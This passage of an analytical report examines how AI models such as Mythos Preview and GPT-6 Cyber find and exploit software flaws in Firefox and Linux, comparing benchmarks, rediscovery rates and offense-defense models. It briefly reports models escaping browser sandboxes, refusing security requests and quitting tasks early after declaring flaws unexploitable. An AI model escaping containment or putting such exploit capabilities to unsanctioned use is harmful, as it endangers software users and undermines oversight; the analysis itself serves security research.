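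Mozilla says that Anthropic's next and stronger model, Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6, but nobody matched the two searches for effort. Mozilla had already fixed most of what Opus 4.6 reported, which left fewer flaws for Mythos Preview to find. Opus 4.6 had only two weeks, which may have held down its count. If its rate of discovery fell as slowly as Lohn and Jackson assume for people (an α of 0.4), it would have needed about 65 times the effort to find 12 times as many flaws. That means searching for two and a half years with the same number of copies of the model, or for two weeks with 65 times as many. The count of 271 is therefore not enough to show that Mythos Preview can find flaws that Opus 4.6 never would.

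Ben Asher and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits for them. To pass, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, which no web page should be able to do. The model made several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000, and succeeded twice.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. In another 29 cases, it gained control of a register, one of the processor's small internal storage locations, but did not complete the exploit. The researchers don't say how many attempts it made. If each model made 300 attempts, the success rate rose from under 1% to 60%.

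Both models had an easier job than a real attacker because the test program imitated the part of Firefox that displays a page, but without the browser's sandbox and several of its other defences. The sandbox would have contained these exploits, although Mythos Preview has escaped browser sandboxes in other work.

Mythos Preview must also have exploited some Firefox flaws more than once to reach 181 successes, because Anthropic had submitted only 112 reports altogether. A second exploit for the same flaw adds almost nothing to an attacker's expected access. The test is better evidence about p, the chance of turning a given flaw into a working exploit, than about how many flaws the model could exploit.

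### A thousand exploits in 30 hours

OpenAI ran a much larger test on the Linux kernel in October 2026, using a security model that it released to selected customers the next month as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline in which "scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws. Later stages confirm each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. The run took 30 hours and cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges for its models.

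| Stage | Flaws | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced in a test environment | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working privilege-escalation exploit | 948 | 55% |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) puts the average cost at $1,279 per exploit, including the money spent on the 1,360 candidates that did not lead to one. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026) reports that the 948 flaws are all different, so this count does not have the Firefox test's problem with repeats. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reports that other people were already publicly discussing about a third of the flaws.

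The 948 exploits would be much less useful to an attacker than one might expect from their number. All of them work only if the attacker already has access to the machine, and if one worked on every Linux machine, as Copy Fail nearly did, the attacker would need the other 947 only as backups.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 exploits with the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model produced 5.7 times as many. Bot Mutiny also reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a standard test of exploit writing, which is only 1.5 times GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1%.

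The two comparisons have different baselines. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model that refuses many security requests, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse fewer. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced security requests and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. If Sol refused some of the work in the Linux run, its 166 exploits understate its ability, and part of the increase to 948 came from fewer refusals.

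The security company Irregular compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular's tasks use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks. Sol did no better on easy tasks than on hard ones, possibly because of refusals or because the labels are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

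### The same two models, compared four ways

The range of results is just as wide for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and two further tests held their effort roughly equal.

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic grades the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two tiers and one in tier 3, while Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

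The other test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 tasks based on known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has one attempt of up to two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Wang and colleagues switched off the standard mitigations for the main results.

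| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the bottom two tiers | 250–275 | 595 | about 2.3 |
| Exploits in ExploitGym | 15 | 157 | 10 |
| New flaws found in Firefox | 22 | 271 | 12 |
| Successes in the Firefox exploit test | 2 | 181 | 90 |

Mythos Preview found minor crashes, the closest thing here to routine flaws, about 2.3 times as often as Opus 4.6, and it wrote ten times as many exploits in the same time limit. If the rate of finding minor crashes measures skill, the returns to skill in exploit writing appear far more than proportional.

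The top tier of the crash test gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 took full control of no programs in 7,000 runs, but it would have about a 5% chance of that result even if its expected number of successes were three. Mythos Preview's ten successes therefore suggest an advantage of at least three times, only a little above 2.3.

Finding a crash and exploiting one are different tasks, and another possible reading is that Anthropic improved its model more at the second. Each skill could then have roughly proportional returns, and measuring ability by counting crashes would make the returns in exploit writing look too steep. Nobody yet has a measure of exploit-writing ability that doesn't itself count exploits, which is what choosing between the two readings would require.

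The ratio also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues did not count an exploit if the model used a different flaw from the one it was given. Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used another flaw, often an easier one nearby. Opus 4.6 ran unauthorised code in 36 tasks, of which 21 did not count for the same reason. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, and if every exploit is counted, Mythos Preview succeeded about six times as often as Opus 4.6 rather than ten.

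### How much is due to computing power and harnesses

ExploitGym suggests that differences in computing power per attempt explain little of the newer models' advantage. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task and produced 120 exploits, while Opus 4.6 cost $21.76 per task and produced 15. Including failed attempts, each exploit cost about $1,300 with Opus 4.6, $420 with the intermediate model GPT-5.4 and $260 with GPT-5.5. The comparison excludes Mythos Preview's costs.

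Giving the weaker model, Opus 4.6, more time did not help either. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to six hours, it reached about 15 exploits in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. This resembles the difference between Lohn and Jackson's searchers with a high and a low α. It is also the best evidence that a more skilled model can do things a weaker one would not do even with a bigger budget.

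But some of that plateau may come from the models giving up early. Opus 4.6 stopped after an average of 67 minutes in the two-hour test. Its successor, Opus 4.7, stopped after 14 minutes and produced only seven exploits. According to the records, it often quit after declaring a flaw unexploitable. Kang and colleagues got much better results from other models by making them continue, so a harness that did the same might have improved the results of both Opus models.

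Only some of the comparisons used the same harness for each model. Anthropic used the same simple harness for Mythos Preview's searches as for its earlier work. In it, one agent ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, other agents search one file each, and a final agent checks the reports. In ExploitGym, each model ran in the harness its maker recommends, and Mythos Preview also had adjusted instructions. OpenAI used one harness for both models in the Linux comparison, but a harness that suits the newer model may not produce the older one's best results.

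ExploitGym scores from different announcements are risky to compare because the test set-ups differ. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. In November, OpenAI gave a lower score, 32.1%, for that model's successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The drop is more likely due to a change in test conditions than to a decline in the model's ability.

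A model can also appear skilled because it remembers what it has read about a flaw. Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when Anthropic asked it to exploit known Linux flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of V8 flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but some of the model's success on the older ones probably came from having read about them.

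The models do not rank neatly by skill. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 of the ExploitGym flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit, and it did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12. An attacker who ran both would have 186 exploits, 18% more than with Mythos Preview alone, so adding a different model can partly substitute for a better one.

### Why a modest gain can produce a large jump

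Suppose 1,000 flaws vary in how hard they are to exploit, and their difficulty follows a bell curve, with most in the middle and few very easy or very hard. Suppose also that a model can exploit every flaw up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The table shows five such models, each better than the last by one standard deviation of difficulty.

| Model | Flaws it can exploit | Compared with the previous model |
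|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | |
| B | 159 | 7 times |
| C | 500 | 3.1 times |
| D | 841 | 1.7 times |
| E | 977 | 1.2 times |

Every step is the same size, but the first multiplies the number of exploits by seven and the last by only 1.2. A test therefore gives the largest ratio when the older model can barely do the task. In the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. If Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time, even a perfect successor would succeed only 1.7 times as often, so it could not repeat the 90-fold jump.

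On the same scale, OpenAI's two results are increases of about 1.4 steps, from 166 to 948 of the 1,724 reproduced Linux flaws, and about 0.4 steps, from 32.1% to 48.5% on ExploitGym. The older model's low starting point thus accounts for some of the contrast between a 5.7-fold and a 1.5-fold increase, but not all of it. Sol's refusals or the general model's lack of security training could explain the remaining difference.

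Exploit writing is especially prone to such jumps because many steps have to go right, as in an exploit chain. When Mythos Preview succeeded in ExploitGym, it took about 225 rounds of work on average. If an exploit needs 20 of those rounds to go right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1.2% of attempts. A model that gets each one right 97% of the time succeeds in 54% of attempts, or 47 times as often. The improvement per step is modest if measured by the success rate, which rises by a factor of 1.2, but large if measured by the number of mistakes, which falls to less than a sixth.

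Wang and colleagues also made the task harder while keeping the models the same. They reran each model on the flaws it had exploited, this time with standard mitigations switched on, including address randomisation and V8's internal sandbox.

| Model | Exploits with mitigations off | Exploits with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
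| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

With the mitigations in place, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 2.9 times to 15 times, though neither model had changed. Some of the exploits may have been lost by chance, since a model can fail at something it managed before. But the pattern is too strong to be chance alone, and it suggests that the returns to skill are steepest on well-defended targets. The mitigations also left the best model with fewer than a third of its exploits, so skill made more difference but every model produced far fewer exploits.

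### Superhuman skill or cheap expert skill

All these ratios compare one model with another. They don't measure either model against the best people, and the AI-risk arguments depend on what happens beyond that level of skill.

Mozilla has said that none of the flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox was beyond an elite human researcher. Mozilla's engineers know the code and had to fix the flaws, so their opinion carries weight. But a flaw can look easy to find once someone has explained it. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections. It depended on two small errors and an arithmetic overflow, which together made an apparently impossible condition true. The flaw lasted 27 years, even though a good engineer can follow the explanation in a few minutes.

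OpenAI's Linux run is the best evidence on the other side. Its exploits used at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). By contrast, Mythos Preview mostly combined techniques that Carlini and colleagues call well understood. They note that most human exploit writers do the same.

The two reports don't contradict each other, because Mozilla was talking about flaws and OpenAI about ways to exploit them. The best human exploit writers have been inventing techniques for decades, and an intelligence agency could secretly have known some of the ten already. But it would be hard for people to invent ten or more in a single 30-hour run.

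New techniques still deserve more attention than their number suggests. A single new technique may work on many flaws that experts had written off as harmless, raising p for all of them, whereas a new flaw gives an attacker only one more thing to exploit. If models do show more-than-proportional returns beyond the human level, new techniques are a likely place for those returns to appear first.

Most of the other evidence is about price and quantity. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

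Experts also benefit from AI models. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that before using Claude he had never found a Linux kernel flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network, and that with Claude he had found several. Other people had found such flaws before, so the model gave him an ability that a few specialists already had.

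Carlini and colleagues say that a skilled researcher has usually needed days to weeks to turn a published flaw into a working exploit. If each exploit takes a week and the researcher costs $5,000 a week, 948 exploits would cost roughly $4.7 million, not counting the cost of finding the flaws. That is about four times what OpenAI's run cost, a useful but moderate saving. The larger change is in time, since the same work would occupy one researcher for about 20 years and OpenAI's system did it in 30 hours. A company could not easily hire several hundred such researchers for a week at any price, because there are so few of them.

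The evidence therefore supports the value of cheap, plentiful expert skill much better than it supports returns to superhuman skill. The steep gains that Anthropic and OpenAI measured came mostly as models rose from well below expert level to near it, and gains can be steep in that range but level off soon after. A test of superhuman returns would need to give strong human teams and a model the same unchanged software, allow the teams ample time and money, and check whether the model still found valuable flaws or exploits that they missed. Nobody has published such a test. OpenAI's ten techniques are a reason to run one, though GPT-6 Astra still could not do some of the most difficult work, such as Irregular's elite tasks.

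Enough expert work can give an attacker much the same results as superhuman skill, at least against software that nobody has searched as hard. But Linux's maintainers could get the same search for the same $1.2 million, and OpenAI's system had already written a patch for each of the 948 flaws.

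## Rediscovery, repair and whether the flaws run out

An attacker can use a zero-day only until someone else finds and fixes it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's staff came across a Firefox flaw while testing the safety of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in May. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that contestants withdrew five of the six Firefox entries because of the fix, and that nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit at the event. OpenAI doesn't say whether all five relied on the same flaw, but one fix seems to have undone several expert teams' work.

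An attacker's advantage depends on the skill of everyone else searching for flaws. Suppose an attacker finds 100 flaws and defenders have already fixed 20 of them, which leaves 80 usable. A better tool then lets the attacker find 200, but defenders use the same tool and fix 160 of those. The attacker now finds twice as many flaws but can use only 40, half as many as before.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

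In 2017, two groups of researchers measured rediscovery and got quite different answers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart took about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years and checked whether anyone else had since published the underlying flaws. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its publication. According to RAND's summary, which Durusau quotes on his blog, a quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile.

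These figures can't both reflect a constant yearly risk of disclosure. If 5.7% of the flaws became public every year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. Ablon and Bogart calculated the two figures by different methods, and Ablon noted in Black Hat conference slides that the rate of rediscovery depends heavily on the period examined. The rate for the first 90 days was less than 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

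Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used public records in *Taking Stock* (2017) to count how often different people had reported the same flaw in browsers and other widely used software. Among more than 4,300 flaws, they estimated that 15–20% were rediscovered within a year, about three times RAND's figure.

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws to software makers often search the same popular products with the same tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. The flaws in RAND's study came from a skilled group that had thought them worth turning into exploits, and these flaws may have been harder to find. Both studies also missed some rediscoveries. Lawfare points out that critics of government stockpiles worry mostly about rival intelligence agencies, which would keep their finds secret, whereas RAND's Ablon and Bogart could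 count only flaws that became public.

Some people in the exploit trade thought RAND's estimated lifetimes were much too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, as saying the average was closer to one year and the maximum about three. He said patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years, so an average over 14 years may already have been out of date when RAND published it.

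OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 suggests that overlap is now much greater. Within about ten days, developers had fixed or started fixing over 100 of the 948 flaws, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more, for a total of roughly 42%. The 300, or 32%, are better evidence that others had found the flaws independently, because OpenAI's own reports may have prompted some of the fixes.

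This differs from RAND's rate of rediscovery because RAND started with secret flaws and measured how quickly they became public, whereas some of the Linux flaws may have been under discussion before OpenAI's system found them. The effect for an attacker is similar, though, because someone who had run the same search in secret would have found that about a third of the results were already public.

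A hint can make rediscovery far easier. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library that he helps to maintain. Minutes after he proposed the fix in public, he saw in his server's logs that strangers were testing for the flaw. They had probably read the fix. He also found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit even when they knew only roughly what the flaw was about. He argues that the traditional embargo no longer gives defenders much time.

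### Whether searching uses up the flaws

Rediscovery is common only if the number of flaws that searchers can find is fairly small. Whether fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer also depends on this number, because removing one of ten flaws matters much more than removing one of ten million.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that if fixes were using up the flaws in a release, people would find fewer of them as the release aged. He tested this on 307 flaws in four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no reliable decline in discoveries for any of the four systems. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

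Rescorla then fitted one curve to all 1,391 flaws with usable dates. On this curve, half the flaws would be gone after about 2.8 years, and the chance of someone rediscovering a given flaw within a year would be about 22%. He thought the curve exaggerated the decline, because his records covered only a few years and missed flaws that took longer to find.

He used these results to question whether people should publish flaws at all. Publishing a flaw, even with a fix, exposes every machine whose owner is slow to install it. Keeping quiet avoids that harm unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In his simplest model, publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

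r × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Here r is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Private harm is the damage attackers do before the flaw becomes public, and public harm is the damage they do afterwards. If r is 20%, publishing is worthwhile only when the private harm would be more than four times the public harm. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

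Rescorla's argument depends on people finding flaws in random order. In a 2004 mailing list discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. If Simon was right, the chance of rediscovery, r, is higher for the flaws people actually find, which strengthens the case for publishing them. Rescorla's data also didn't measure effort, so the steady rate of discovery could have come from a growing number of people searching a shrinking supply of flaws.

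*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) did find that reports of flaws in old code became less frequent over time. The study covered fifteen versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated the oldest code from code added later. The oldest code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version and accounted for 62% of the reported flaws. The decline in reports of flaws in this code had strong statistical support but was slow, and half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light. An earlier analysis by Ozment had suggested faster depletion, but he later added a note asking readers to use the new results instead.

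*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although programmers were not necessarily writing safer code than before. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no such improvement in 292 reports from Mozilla, 66 from the Apache web server and 21 from the related program Tomcat. At Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. That supports the suspicion that changes in effort can hide changes in the supply of flaws or be mistaken for them.

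Discoveries since 2026 suggest a narrower reading of the OpenBSD result. Ozment and Schechter chose a system whose developers were famous for auditing their code, and reports of old flaws were becoming rarer. But Mythos Preview found a flaw there that had lasted 27 years, and OpenAI's models later found another that had lasted 23. Both were already in the code during the original study. The searchers of the time were running out of flaws they could find, so whether flaws run out depends on who is searching.

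Some researchers think the supply of flaws is practically endless for everyone. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues this from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as never leaking a password. Spring infers that nobody can list all the flaws in modern software and there will always be more to find. He recommends investing in fast patching and in systems that can withstand attacks.

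The theorem is weaker evidence for an endless supply of flaws than Spring suggests. It rules out a method that works on every program, but programmers can still write a particular program so that they can prove it has certain properties. The theorem also doesn't show how many of the remaining flaws an attacker could find or exploit. Spring's advice would still make sense if the supply were finite but too large for anyone to clear soon.

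### When both sides search harder

AI is making attackers and defenders better searchers at the same time, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of this. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defenders find D, and any flaw the defenders find is useless to the attacker. The expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is:

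zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

This holds as long as neither side has found every flaw. The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally well.

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once defenders have found half of the flaws, further searching mostly removes flaws the attacker would otherwise have had. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defender must leave gaps in the line until it has enough troops to cover all of it.

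Greater skill gives the attacker more zero-days without changing the overall pattern. If the attacker always finds twice as many flaws as the defenders, up to all 100, the number of zero-days peaks at 50 rather than 25. The peak still comes when the defenders have found half the flaws, and the number still falls to zero when they have found them all.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

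- What the attacker finds is unrelated to what the defenders find.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search.
- Each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds if the two sides' discoveries are related or if searching brings diminishing returns. They note that automated tools might make those discoveries overlap more, which would help defenders, so they consider the short-term effect of better tools uncertain. In the long run, they think defenders would clearly benefit if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their software, and find them faster than programmers added new ones.

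Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes another model with a more hopeful result for defenders. In this model, better tools help defenders more than attackers because they lead defenders to flaws that attackers have already stockpiled. Katie Moussouris, who presented the model, argued that expert attackers were too good to need tools. That looks less true now that expert exploit writers, such as those at XBOW, rely on AI agents.

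The overlap between two searches roughly shows where Linux is on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If each side's finds are a random sample of the flaws, defenders have found about the same share of all flaws as of the attacker's. Other people were discussing about 32% of OpenAI's flaws, or 42% with the fixes included. Both figures are below the halfway point, so further searching by both sides would still leave attackers with more zero-days. The true share is probably lower, because everyone tends to find the easiest flaws first, which inflates the overlap.

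Passing the halfway point may also help defenders little at first. The number of zero-days starts to fall there, but an attacker often needs only one. If each zero-day in the table is enough by itself, an attacker with nine can get in just as surely as one with 25, and the chance of access doesn't fall much until defenders are close to the bottom of the table. The decline matters sooner if the attacker needs to chain several zero-days together, or if only a few of the flaws are exploitable.

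The model also treats all defenders as one party that shares everything it finds, but governments may prefer to keep flaws for their own use. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* uses game theory to study this choice and predicts that at least one state will have an incentive to stockpile flaws instead of securing its own systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Such an organisation may still be in the phase that favours attackers long after the best defenders have left it.

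### The claim that defenders can find them all

Mozilla believes defenders can find every flaw. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technical officer, as writing in April 2026 that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". Mozilla had previously thought it unrealistic to prevent every exploit, and aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Holley now thought defenders had a chance to win "decisively".

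He argues from two observations. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that human experts could find and Mythos Preview could not, and the model had found nothing that an elite researcher couldn't have found. If there are no flaws that only a superhuman searcher could find, a model that matches the best people can eventually clear the code of flaws. But the second observation covers only the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so it doesn't rule out others beyond the model's ability.

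In November 2026, searchers found another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Whether this contradicts Holley's claim depends on when the flaws entered the code. If programmers added all 81 after April, or about 12 a month, Mythos Preview's April search could have been complete. Of the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found earlier, 14 were of high severity, and the same proportion of Mythos Preview's 271 would be about 172. If all 81 were already in the code in April, Mythos Preview would therefore have found at most 68% of the high-severity flaws there. Probably some of the 81 were there in April and the rest were added later.

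Linux gives stronger evidence that one round of searching is not enough. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had flagged hundreds of possible flaws in the kernel and automatically produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits. By the end of the summer, developers had fixed well over 3,000 flaws with CVE numbers in three successive kernel releases. In October, OpenAI's newer model still produced exploits for 948 flaws. The newer pipeline and its $1.2 million budget account for part of the increase, but there were clearly still many flaws for a better searcher to find.

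New code guarantees that the supply never quite runs out. If programmers add b flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a share f of those present each month, the number settles at:

flaws present = b / f

If the program gains 20 new flaws a month and defenders fix 5% of its existing flaws each month, the total settles at 400, and the average flaw lasts 20 months. If defenders fix half of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at 40, and the average flaw lasts two months.

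Defenders can therefore gain a great deal without finding the last flaw. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8, and developers had fixed three of them within days of their introduction. An attacker who needs weeks to build a reliable exploit chain would have little use for a flaw that lasts a few days. Once defenders have dealt with the old flaws, searching each change as programmers make it may help more than occasionally searching the whole program.

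### Repair as the bottleneck

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only half of them in time, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until both have found every flaw. With 100 flaws and both sides searching equally well, the attacker has about 22 zero-days when each side has found 25 flaws, about 47 when each has found 75, and 50 when each has found them all. More searching starts to help the defenders before that point only if they fix more than half of what they find.

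Linux's maintainers are struggling to keep up with security reports. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), each kernel release from 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. The count rose to around 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. Linux had started assigning its own CVE numbers before version 6.9, so that change does not explain the increase. Reports to the maintainers rose even faster, from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the private list for security reports "almost entirely unmanageable" in May.

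Much of this work does little for security. Most of the new flaws are minor or affect obsolete hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, handled 648 proposed changes for version 7.3. He estimated that between a third and a half of them were low-priority fixes, cleanups or clarifications prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. Some reports describe flaws that don't exist, and dismissing one may take a maintainer as long as understanding a real flaw.

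A CVE number can add pressure to fix the wrong things. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, writes as someone who packages software for Gentoo, a Linux distribution. Whether a bug is a real vulnerability often depends on how people use the program. Someone may assign a CVE number with an absurdly high severity score before the maintainer has considered this, and users' security scanners will then flag the program until a fix arrives. When a project's maintainers fall behind, people who depend on it take on the repairs. Górny worries that these overstretched volunteers may make things worse.

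His worry has some basis in older records. Before AI wrote many fixes, about 7% of security fixes in open-source software did not fully remove the flaw, and nearly 5% damaged the program in some other way. At those rates, fixing all 948 Linux flaws would leave about 66 partly open, and up to 47 of the fixes would cause new problems. AI-written fixes may be better or worse, but someone still has to check them.

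AI can do a good deal of the repair work if experts supervise it. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, engineers from Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects. By June they had identified hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of fixes. The engineers checked every issue by hand before passing it on, because the model also produced many false alarms. They used AI to remove duplicates, filter weak reports and draft patches, so maintainers received fewer and better reports. This moves some of the work from volunteers to paid experts, who are also scarce.

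Maintainers can also delete code instead of repairing it. Earlier in 2026, Linux's developers removed a group of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. That code had contained dozens of flaws with CVE numbers. Deleting it removed those flaws and any undiscovered ones, and left less code to check. This works only for features that hardly anyone uses, but those often have the fewest people willing to maintain them.

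A good repair helps only once it reaches users. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved its regular updates to a two-week cycle because AI was finding so many bugs.

### How long a lead in skill lasts

An attacker with a better model than everyone else can find flaws that defenders can't yet find. No leading AI company has stayed far ahead of the others for long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in early May Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had nearly caught up. Neither company offered its model's full hacking abilities to the public. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reserved versions with fewer safeguards for approved defenders.

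These restrictions give defenders a head start if they hold. But a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Help Net Security.

The head start ends when similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw access. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. TechSpot reports that one open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has already helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

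If open-weight models stay as far behind OpenAI's as they are now, someone could use one to repeat OpenAI's October search of Linux in April or May 2027. To fix all 948 flaws by then, maintainers would need to fix about 146 a month. That volume is feasible, since version 7.2 fixed over 1,500 flaws and a new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, but reviewing so many fixes for serious flaws on top of their other work would be hard.

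The actual deadline could be earlier or later than the estimate. The estimate compares models on tests, and a good harness can make up some of the difference, as Kang and colleagues showed with two open-weight models. An attacker also wouldn't need to repeat the whole search, because a small part of it might produce one usable exploit. But a weaker model might need a much larger budget than OpenAI's to find the same flaws.

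A lead can also go on paying after it has ended. An attacker who is ahead for six months can build up a stockpile and use it later. Suppose the attacker holds k flaws, each sufficient for the attack, and defenders who have caught up have an independent chance r of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one survives is:

P = 1 − r^k

With 20 flaws in the stockpile and an r of 90%, the attacker has an 88% chance of keeping at least one. Defenders would have to raise r to 99% to cut that chance to 18%. In the studies of human searchers, rediscovery has never come close to 90%, and even on Linux the known overlap was 32–42%.

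The formula overstates the attacker's prospects in one respect, because flaws in a stockpile often have something in common. If the attacker found all 20 in the same neglected part of a program, they could all disappear at once when defenders examine or delete that code. The withdrawals from Pwn2Own suggest that this can happen even to several expert teams working separately. An attacker who wants the stockpile to last therefore needs flaws in unrelated parts of the system, which are harder to collect during a short lead.

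## The delay between a fix and a protected machine

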